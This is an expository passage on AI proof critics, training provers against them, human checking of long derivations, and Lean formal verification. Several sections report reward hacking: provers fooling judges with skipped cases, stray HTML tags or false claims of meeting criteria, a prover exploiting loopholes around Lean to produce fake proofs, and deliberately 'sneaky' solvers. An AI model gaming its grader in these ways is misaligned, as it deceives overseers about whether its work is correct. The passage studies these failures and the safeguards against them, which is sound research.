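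Even the gains with a reference are uncertain, because all the training data come from four competitions, including the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and a grader can benefit from knowing the problems. Planted errors were poor training data for SCRIT too, and TROJAN does not yet show that better-designed errors can teach a critic to judge an unfamiliar proof.

### Using the critic to train a prover

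Once a critic can score proofs, its scores can train a prover. Shao and colleagues started with the critic's score as the whole reward. They then noticed that the prover, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, tended to call the proof correct even where the critic easily found flaws. They changed the reward to cover both parts:

reward = 0.76 × critic's score for the proof + 0.24 × score reward for the self-assessment × meta-verifier's rating of it

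Here the score reward compares the prover's own score with the critic's. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the prover's self-assessment describes the faults accurately and nothing if it calls the proof correct. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The prover therefore gets some reward for reporting flaws accurately, but much more for fixing the proof before submitting it.

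For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, revised the best proofs, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and four at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. It did much better than the loop caught in the Cognitive Well, although the two systems worked on different problems.

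### Provers that exploit their critics

A prover trained on a critic's scores learns to write whatever the critic passes. If the critic tends to accept "the other case is similar" when it is not, proofs that use the phrase to skip the hard case earn rewards and become more common. Such exploitation is difficult to measure on proofs, so most of the evidence comes from problems with short answers. Researchers can hide those answers during training and use them afterwards to check whether the solver improved.

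Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the AIME, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) saw approval rise without any clear gain in accuracy when small models solved grade-school problems, though better judges approved fewer wrong answers. One approved answer was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

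Provers often fool judges with tricks cruder than a hidden error. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a solver fooled a small judge with surplus brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge had the right answer. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to meet the grading criteria while leaving out the derivation they required. Large judges have similar weaknesses that a prover could find. Gonzalez and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro gave a quarter of the marks to a coherent proof of something unrelated to the problem. Checking proofs in Lean does not remove the risk either. The prover in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) used loopholes in the software around Lean to produce fake proofs until the developers closed them.

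The most direct evidence on ordinary-language proofs is more reassuring. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter prover on scores from gpt-oss-20b, which had a marking scheme for each problem. When a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, tested the prover, reinforcement learning had raised its score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proof problems but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. An experienced member of the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the prover was exploiting Gemini. The reader and Gemini disagreed most over a proof for the 2025 IMO, which the reader rejected for an algebraic error and too many gaps. This check covered only Gemini, so it does not rule out that the prover exploited gpt-oss-20b, the grader it was trained against.

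One safeguard is to give the judge an opponent's view. Kenton and colleagues had their model also act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the real answers. More importantly, accuracy did not then decline, which matters when there are no answers to show when to stop training. But the critic can exploit the judge as well. In early trials, critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, but it also excludes arguments that need more room, as an objection to a research proof often would.

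Other safeguards change the judge's instructions or the training. *OPD Before RL* used a stricter judge that was told to ignore claims of success and quote the passage that met each criterion. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that exploitation fell when training penalised either drift from the original model or large gradients. Gradients are large when a small change to the model would sharply change its reward.

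DeepSeek kept retraining the critic on the prover's newest proofs so that its training data would include new tricks as they appeared. This works only if at least some of the critiques identify those tricks. The prover also starts each round as a copy of the critic, so the two may miss the same errors. *QED* switched to a more independent checker for that reason.

None of these measures shows whether the prover has started exploiting the critic. A team can check by having experts regularly grade a small sample of the prover's proofs without seeing the critic's scores. If the critic's scores keep rising and the experts' grades do not, further training against that critic will probably make the proofs more persuasive without making them more correct.

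## Helping people check long derivations

Experts grading a prover's output can take days to read a long derivation. A critic can show them where to look first, but they must decide how much to trust it and what to read when it finds no errors.

### A procedure for the reader

These steps suit a derivation that is too long for the reader to check every line:

1. Write down the claim before running the critic, including its assumptions and the values it covers. Compare it with the last line of the derivation, since a sound argument may prove something else.
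2. Give the critic the whole derivation in a new session and ask for a list of suspected errors. Each entry should quote the faulty words, explain the fault and offer something to test, such as a value for which the step fails.
3. Check each entry and mark it confirmed, refuted or undecided.
4. Work backwards from the claim. List the results that the last step uses, then the results that those use. Read every part whose failure would bring down the conclusion, whether or not the critic flagged it.
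5. Record which parts nobody has read, which flags remain undecided, and which model served as the critic.

The new session in step 2 keeps the critic from seeing earlier drafts and discussions. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for solving research problems, reports that a critic that could see the history accepted drafts of an incomplete solution seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. Song's test on code found no significant benefit from a new session, so the precaution may not always help, but it takes almost no effort.

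If the list of flags is long, a second model can sort it first, as in OSVerify. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an audit of published AI papers that did the same and separated invalid proofs from typos and wrong cross-references. The second model may discard a real error, so step 4 should not depend on its list.

Step 4 takes the most time. It matters because AI-written proofs often give the routine parts in detail and the hardest part only briefly, as the First Proof referees found.

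A paper by the statistician Tianle Liu (2026), *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, gives an example of the record in step 5. It is about how many random rotations in coordinate planes are needed to produce a nearly uniform random rotation in n dimensions. Liu developed the proof with GPT-5.6 Sol in about three days and spent another day on repairs and audits. A collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. Liu treats agreement among these audits as a reason for further checking, and calls the paper a preliminary report. Liu reports having checked the theorem, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, but not having finished checking several technical derivations line by line. A separate section lists the shortest chain of results leading to the theorem, which a reader needs for step 4.

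### What a flag or a clean report is worth

Suppose that 30% of derivations like the one being checked contain an error, and that the critic performs as well as GPT-5.5-xhigh did on VerifierBench, where it caught 73.3% of flawed proofs and accepted 78.9% of correct ones. Of 1,000 such derivations, 300 are flawed, and the critic flags 220 of these and passes 80. Of the 700 correct ones, it flags 148 and passes 552. So 60% of the derivations it flags are flawed (220 of 368), as are 13% of those it passes (80 of 632).

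In general, if p is the chance of an error before the check, c the catch rate and a the acceptance rate, then

chance of an error after a flag = pc ÷ [pc + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

chance of an error after a clean report = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)a]

The table compares GPT-5.5-xhigh with Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted 96.4% of correct proofs on the same test but caught only 37.9% of flawed ones.

| Chance of an error beforehand | GPT-5.5-xhigh, after a flag | GPT-5.5-xhigh, after a clean report | Claude Opus 4.8, after a flag | Claude Opus 4.8, after a clean report |
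|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 4% | 54% | 7% |
| 30% | 60% | 13% | 82% | 22% |
| 60% | 84% | 34% | 94% | 49% |

The estimate of how likely a derivation is to be correct before it is checked matters as much as the choice of critic. A derivation that was probably wrong is still more doubtful after GPT-5.5-xhigh finds no errors than one that was very likely right is after being flagged.

These figures apply before the reader has examined the flags. Refuting every flag lowers the chance of an error, but not to zero, because a critic can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Suppose this happens with 10 of every 100 flawed proofs. Of the 1,000 derivations, 30 flawed ones and 148 correct ones would then have only false flags. If a reader refuted every flag on one of these, the chance that it contained an error would still be 17% (30 ÷ 178), slightly more than after a clean report.

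A confirmed flag means that a step is wrong, but the conclusion may still hold. OSVerify found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints, and the main results of all 11 still held.

Reading the important parts adds evidence beyond the critic's report. If the reader would notice half of the errors that the critic missed, finding none after a clean report lowers the chance of an error from 13% to about 7%. This assumes that the reader and the critic miss different errors. A reader who skims whatever the critic passed will do worse.

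The VerifierBench rates may not apply to the user's derivation, because the test includes a disproportionate share of proofs that are hard to judge and because checking a long derivation in parts produces more false flags. A user who has measured the critic's rates on similar derivations should use those in the formulas instead.

### Experiments on people with critiques

There is little direct evidence on long derivations. The controlled studies in mathematics use school problems, and the closest large study of people working with a critic uses short pieces of code.

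In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging a solution. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, for tasks that included 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese high school mathematics exams. People who answered alone got 66.3% right. Those who compared two other people's solutions before answering got 82.5%, and those who also saw two critiques of the solutions got 90.6%. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question.

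Part of this gain comes from extra labour, because the last group drew on four other people's work. A majority vote among five people answering alone reached 81.8%, so the critiques added about nine points beyond the effect of the extra labour.

The researchers then replaced the human solutions and critiques with those of two Qwen2.5 models and used harder questions. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

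| What the reader saw | Accuracy, 7B model | Accuracy, 72B model | Confidence, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43.8% | 43.8% | 2.2 |
| Two solutions | 53.1% | 68.8% | 3.4 |
| Critiques of the solutions as well | 56.3% | 70.3% | 3.6 |
| Critiques of those critiques as well | 54.7% | 65.6% | 3.5 |

Readers given critiques beat the models' own first answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, but most of the benefit came from seeing the solutions. The critiques added three points with the smaller model and less than two with the larger, a difference of one question in 64. Another layer of critiques slightly lowered accuracy. Wen and colleagues interpret the results as support for people overseeing stronger models through critiques, but that support is weak for AI-written critiques in mathematics.

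How the solver writes may matter as much as whether the reader has a critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school problem, without critiques. When the researchers trained a solver only to reach the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. The contractors also judged them more slowly and less accurately.

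The researchers then trained the solver against a much smaller model that predicted whether a solution was correct. The solver earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the small model, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Between rounds, they retrained the small model on the solver's latest attempts. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The helpful solver wrote more clearly but got fewer answers right than the one trained only on correctness.

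Later work has not gone much beyond short problems. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested four ways of displaying a solution on 125 undergraduates, again with planted errors in grade-school mathematics. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people graded full proofs. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing graders a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini, and the graders' agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the summaries introduced no bias, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and it does not show whether the graders became more accurate.

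The study of code is older but closer to the procedure above. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Their reviews missed fewer serious problems than those by people working alone. They also contained fewer invented or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews but more than the unaided ones, so people removed only some of the critic's false flags.

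McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second readers rated only 6% of answers first rated flawless that poorly. The gap overstates the critic's effect on readers, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

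A smaller experiment shows why the reader should not look only at the flags. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed short programs with planted faults, some without help and some with a review by GPT-4. With GPT-4's review, developers kept 89% of the issues it raised and commented mostly on the places it had pointed out. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no more of the serious ones. In a third condition, developers received a review that covered every planted fault and was presented as automatic. Even then they saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

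This suggests doing step 4 before opening the critic's list, at least for the few most important parts. None of these experiments tested that order on mathematics.

### Critics on working papers

Mathematicians and computer scientists already use critics on much longer texts, but most of the evidence comes from their own accounts. Before automating the labelling for DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues gave human annotators several analyses of each proof written by the critic, and the annotators judged the reported faults. In their experience, judging reported faults was easier than searching for faults, but they had no comparison group.

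In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (October 2026), the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI over several months to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It flagged mistakes in five, all of which he confirmed. One was in his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem misdescribed certain maps, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. Its other findings included counterexamples to published theorems.

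Castillo-Ramirez values the method mainly because a concrete flag takes minutes to check, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He says he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed. All five flags were confirmed, which is encouraging, but a run of five would still occur about one time in 20 if only 55% of such flags were real. GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly flagged 21% of correct proofs on VerifierBench. A critic that wrongly flagged correct papers at that rate would have raised six or seven false flags in three dozen papers, but he reports none, which is another reason not to apply benchmark rates directly to published work.

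The largest survey comes from trials of a Google tool that reviews papers before submission. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes trials with authors at STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, and at ICML, a machine learning conference. The STOC version focused on errors in proofs. The later version divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the harder ones and combines the findings into a report.

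| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theoretical gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Would use it again | 97% | 92.1% |

At STOC, 11.6% is about 14 authors. One respondent described a simple bug that went unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new or changed technical content to fix. Google's own researchers collected these opinions from people who chose to reply, so the percentages do not give an error rate for submissions.

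The first two rows of the table show that nearly everyone found the feedback helpful, although more than 40% of the STOC respondents did not consider it mostly factual. Both can be true because authors know their own proofs and can often dismiss a false complaint quickly. A referee or an outside reader has to work out whether the complaint is correct, so the same feedback may be much less useful to them.

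*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment that measured a different outcome, whether authors revised their papers. Researchers emailed some authors a link to AI feedback on their recent preprints and sent nothing to a control group. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), the experiment covered 31,020 manuscripts, and the feedback raised the share of papers revised within a month by 12.55% relative to the control group. The effect was larger for authors with less access to other feedback. AI feedback therefore causes authors to revise, but a revision may correct a proof, improve the wording or change something the AI wrongly flagged as an error.

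### How a critic can mislead its reader

A report that lists no errors can make a reader stop looking for them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a similar risk outside mathematics in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then had them check its answers by searching online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. In another study with 192 participants, reading GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. Neither study gave people a report listing no errors in a proof, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

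A report can also point to the right place but understate the problem. The critic in *ProofCouncil* passed a solution that human referees rejected. The solution relied on a technical claim that its cited references did not prove. When the researchers later gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, the model partly identified this weak point but recommended only minor revisions. Readers should therefore judge for themselves how serious a flagged problem is, especially when the result depends on that step.

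False flags take up time even when they persuade nobody. Jayaram and colleagues list false claims that a proof is wrong among the problems that authors reported most often. They also calculate that running a critic many times can give the reader a long list of issues to check and still miss the critical one. If each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, ten runs produce about 100 issues, with a 35% chance that the critical one is not among them. In another *ProofCouncil* case, the critic rejected every draft of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions, so an author who kept revising until the critic accepted it would never have submitted it.

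A wrong critique does more damage when it is convincing. The closest experiments are on consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and a person judges it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several studies in which the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate than when two advisers argued for opposite answers, and in studies with human advisers, many mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A critic that is trying to be accurate will mislead less often than an adviser told to defend a wrong answer. Still, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced systems may learn to exploit people's existing beliefs and biases. If a flagged error would overturn the main result, the reader can ask another model to defend the step and then compare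 both arguments with the text.

The claim that critics weaken their users' understanding rests mostly on opinion. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) reports a worry that mathematicians who rely too heavily on AI will lose some of their own intuition, but does not measure whether this happens. The narrowed attention that Tufano and colleagues observed is a related effect, but they observed it in programming and only within single reviews.

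Critics may also help people learn. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that comments on students' proofs at Imperial College London. Its feedback on early undergraduate homework was about as good as human experts', but it had significant gaps on more advanced questions. This result does not show that students learned more from the feedback. Readers who want to keep a working grasp of a derivation can try to reconstruct its main argument from memory after step 4, then reread any part they cannot recall.

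## Formal proof checking compared with critique in ordinary language

Critique models and careful readers can both accept an invalid step. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, almost eliminates that risk once someone has written the argument in it. But Lean cannot show that the formal version has the same meaning as the original, and several disputes over machine-checked proofs in 2026 were about that question.

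### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The definitions fix the meaning of every term, and most authors take them from Mathlib, a large shared library. The statement is the claim, written in those terms. The proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases". Lean expands the tactics into a complete record of the inferences. A small program called the kernel then checks that each inference obeys a fixed set of logical rules and that the result is exactly the statement.

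This design limits what a user has to trust. Even if a tactic contains bugs or a language model chose it by trial and error, the kernel should reject any invalid inference that results.

A Lean proof can also have gaps. Its author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add axioms, which Lean assumes without proof. A built-in command lists everything a theorem assumes. For the theorems in *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which concern the equations of fluid flow, the command lists Lean's three standard axioms and no "sorry".

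The kernel can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted because of a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within about an hour, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, says that a separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but that Kumar could exploit a different bug in nanoda at the same time. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) listed fixes for three more bugs of this kind, which AI-driven attacks on the kernel had uncovered.

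Exploiting the July bug required a program built to trick the kernel, so the bug casts little doubt on ordinary mathematics. Such bugs matter more when a prover is rewarded for anything Lean accepts, since LongCat-Flash-Prover had already found loopholes in the software around Lean. Rechecking a proof with the newest version of Lean and with a second checker reduces the risk.

### The square-root solution in Lean

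Steps 1 to 3 of the square-root solution show that if √(x + 7) = x − 5, then x = 2 or x = 9. Lean accepts a proof of this. Step 4 claims the converse, which in Lean reads:

```
theorem step4 (x : ℝ) (h : x = 2 ∨ x = 9) : √(x + 7) = x - 5
```

The solver's reason is that squaring preserves equality. But the proof has to go the other way, from a² = b² to a = b, where a is √(x + 7) and b is x − 5. Mathlib has a rule for that, but it requires the author to prove that a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. The first condition holds because a square root is never negative. The second holds for x = 9, where it becomes 4 ≥ 0. For x = 2 it becomes −3 ≥ 0, which cannot be proved, so Lean reports an unfinished goal at that line.

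The message shows exactly where the proof stops, but it doesn't show that step 4 is false. Lean gives similar messages when a claim is true but the author has not yet found the proof, or has coded a sound step badly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had this problem when they used Lean to label steps. A critic can show that step 4 is false by pointing out that x = 2 gives 3 = −3.

| | Lean | Critic |
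|---|---|---|
| Certainty | An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, unless the kernel has a bug | Approval only lowers the chance of an error |
| Coverage | Every inference, but only in material that someone has formalized | Any text, though the critic may skim or skip steps |
| Cost | From hours of computing with a frontier model to long expert work | Often under a cent for a short proof |
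| Explanation | The exact goal that remains unproved | A reason in words, which may be wrong |
| What the user must trust | The statement, definitions, axioms and kernel | The model's knowledge and judgement |

A proof that Lean accepts is close to conclusive, but a failed attempt is little indication of whether the claim is true. Critique in ordinary language is better at refuting a claim than confirming it, because a critic's approval is weak evidence, while a counterexample it supplies can quickly settle the question.

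### Statement fidelity

Statement fidelity means that the formal statement says what the original claim means. Lean cannot check this, because it never sees the original.

Division by zero shows how formalizing a statement can change its meaning. A function in Lean returns a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets x/0 = 0. This causes no contradiction, because the rules of division that need a nonzero denominator include that as a condition. But "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, and Lean accepts a proof of it with x = 0. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 restores the intended meaning and makes the statement unprovable.

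*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which Lean accepts a statement about a number that was never properly defined. Suppose a writer defines n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, since x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so in Lean n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

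They also show that no program can detect every such case. When the equations have enough unknowns, deciding whether a number like n exists is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can answer for all inputs. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on ordinary mathematics.

Translations into formal language have sometimes gone badly wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI,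 describes an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings in material that had passed Lean's check. Some were theorems whose assumptions can never all hold, which makes them vacuously true.

A formal statement can also be accurate but cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is all a disproof needs. The six accompanying papers also state, among other things, that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the Lean theorem about one space does not establish.

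### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The best-known challenge to a formal statement in 2026 concerned a conjecture by Alain Connes. Every countable group has an associated von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same one. Connes conjectured that this never happens if the group is ICC and has property (T). ICC means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and property (T) restricts how the group can act on other spaces.

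On August 1, OpenAI announced a disproof with 37,000 lines of Lean. J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied the next day that it was "invalid" and that the conjecture "remains open", words that theHigherGeometer (2026) was still passing on in mid-September. Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's groups has neither property. According to 梦晨, Nielsen suggested three ways in which Lean could have accepted the proof anyway:

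- The code's definition of property (T) differs from the standard one.
- The proof covers only part of the group but counts for all of it.
- The group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written description.

The conjecture could still hold despite the checked proof if the code defines ICC, property (T) or the algebra in a nonstandard way. The kernel exists to reject invalid proofs, and an inaccurate description of the groups would not affect the result, because any pair of groups with the stated properties is a counterexample. Readers therefore need to check only that the definitions are standard, which takes much less work than tracing 37,000 lines.

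Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, which accepted them, but this cannot settle the dispute either. If Lean accepts both that OpenAI's group is ICC and that Nielsen's version of it is not, the two files must describe different groups or use different definitions. Nielsen had not independently checked whether OpenAI's second group is ICC, and the usual form of the conjecture requires only one group of the pair to meet the conditions.

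The strongest evidence against Nielsen's conclusion is a second counterexample, which would refute Connes's rigidity conjecture even if Nielsen had found a real fault in OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, constructed a different pair of groups with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou used Lean for selected parts and checked the rest as an ordinary proof. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. In the basic pair, one group has elements that return to the identity after exactly four repetitions and the other has none, so the two cannot be the same group. MathWorld's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* now lists the conjecture as disproved.

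### When the Lean proof is not the written proof

Even if the formal statement is faithful to the problem, proving it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Suppose a user gives a model the square-root solution and asks for a Lean proof that 9 is the largest solution. The model can test both candidates, discard 2 and produce a proof that Lean accepts, even though step 4 of the written solution is false.

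Bastounis and colleagues examined this kind of mismatch in autumn 2026. Their study consists of worked examples, so it gives no error rate. They first gave GPT-6 Astra two short proofs to translate into Lean. One was a wrong proof of a true claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. It factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) = 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The other proof was correct, but the model replaced its main step with a simpler argument. Lean accepted both translations, and neither acceptance depended on the original reasoning.

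They then compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and described two mismatches:

- In one lemma, the written proof bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result.
- In a later estimate involving pressure, the Lean version has a different bound, which includes a quantity that the written bound avoids, and it reaches that bound by another method.

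Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem and do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written lemmas need the same refereeing as any others. Their examples support this, although two mismatches in a very long proof, selected by researchers who were looking for them, cannot show how common the problem is. Mismatches arise because a system that revises its code until Lean accepts it does not have to keep the original argument, and must find another if that argument is wrong.

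OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it released in October because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and two proofs that depended on it, as Nagashima (2026) reports in *ProofStudio*. Many of the 722 had Lean versions, but Nagashima does not say whether these three did, so the withdrawal is no evidence that an error passed Lean's checks. If Lean had accepted the main theorem of one of them, the sign error could have invalidated the written proof without making the theorem false.

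### How fast formalization has become

In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues gave the slowness of formalization as a reason to check proofs in structured ordinary language instead. They wrote that formalizing research "can take months or years of expert effort", partly because Lean's libraries lacked much of modern mathematics.

That estimate soon stopped holding for the leading AI companies. On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean proof of the company's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The model Sol wrote the proof's 1.2 million lines in three weeks, and the code is public in plby's *Erdos90*. The proof includes hard theorems from global class field theory, a branch of number theory. In an account on skybrian-links, one writer describes the code as sometimes horrible and sometimes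 decent, and recalls considering the formalization of class field theory a fantasy a month earlier.

By September, GPT-6 Astra needed 17 hours to formalize and check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, according to company figures collected in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. Finding the proof had taken about 88 hours. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and the company had a Lean version of the proof the next day.

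These times come from a company with its own frontier models and extensive computing power. Others still have to wait for their proofs to be checked. In September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge held back one of their results on fluid equations because its Lean verification had not finished, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. Zhou formalized only parts of the Connes counterexample. The estimate of "months or years" is out of date as a general rule, but a mathematician with an ordinary subscription cannot count on formalizing a proof in a day.

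There is less evidence on how much AI helps individual people. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people with at least basic knowledge of Lean to formalize six written proofs each, three with any tools they liked and three without AI. An attempt counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to tools raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). It had no significant effect on time, but the interval for the average change ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the study could not have detected a moderate reduction.

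The participant who relied most on AI had limited experience with Lean and mathematics and formalized only one problem correctly. Most of the others wrote much of the proof themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. Collins and colleagues ran the study before coding agents became popular, so current tools can probably do more than those the participants used. It is still hard to judge whether a formal statement is right, however, so a novice with a better tool may only produce wrong statements faster.

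### Checking single steps mechanically

Some systems formalize a solution step by step and use a machine to check only the steps suited to it. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a model's reasoning into its own small language instead of Lean. Each step must list the earlier claims it uses and must be a computation, an assumption, a deduction or the final conclusion.

A program reruns every computation, checks that no step relies on a later one, and tests any conditions it can. A language model evaluates the rest, one deduction at a time. If a check fails, the solver receives the step number and the reason, and can try again up to five times.

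A model that has seen a faulty solution may translate the problem unfaithfully, leaving out a condition so that the solution appears valid. To guard against this, VeryTrace extracts the conditions from the problem alone in one call, then translates the solution in another.

With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking as the solver, VeryTrace raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 83.3% to 90.0%, or from 25 to 27 of the 30 problems. On a robot planning task, where a program can test every move, it raised success from 60.3% to 89.3%. On questions about family relationships, which require little computation, VeryTrace scored 70.0%, and a method that had the model question its own answer scored 70.3%. VeryTrace's advantage thus appears on tasks where machine checks apply. Zhong and colleagues measured final answers after repair, so these figures do not show how often the system finds the first wrong step or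 flags a correct step as wrong.

Whether VeryTrace would catch step 4 of the square-root solution depends on the translation. If the translator writes the step as a computation at x = 2, the program compares 3 with −3 and rejects it. If the translator instead writes it as a deduction from "squaring preserves equality", a language model again judges whether the step is valid. Safe, a 2025 system cited by Zhong and colleagues, translates reasoning into Lean itself. This makes the check of each inference stricter, but the result still depends on the translator.

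### Proofs that nobody reads

Alpöge released the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not its very long draft in ordinary language. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Nobody will read either proof in full, and mathematicians disagree about whether that matters.

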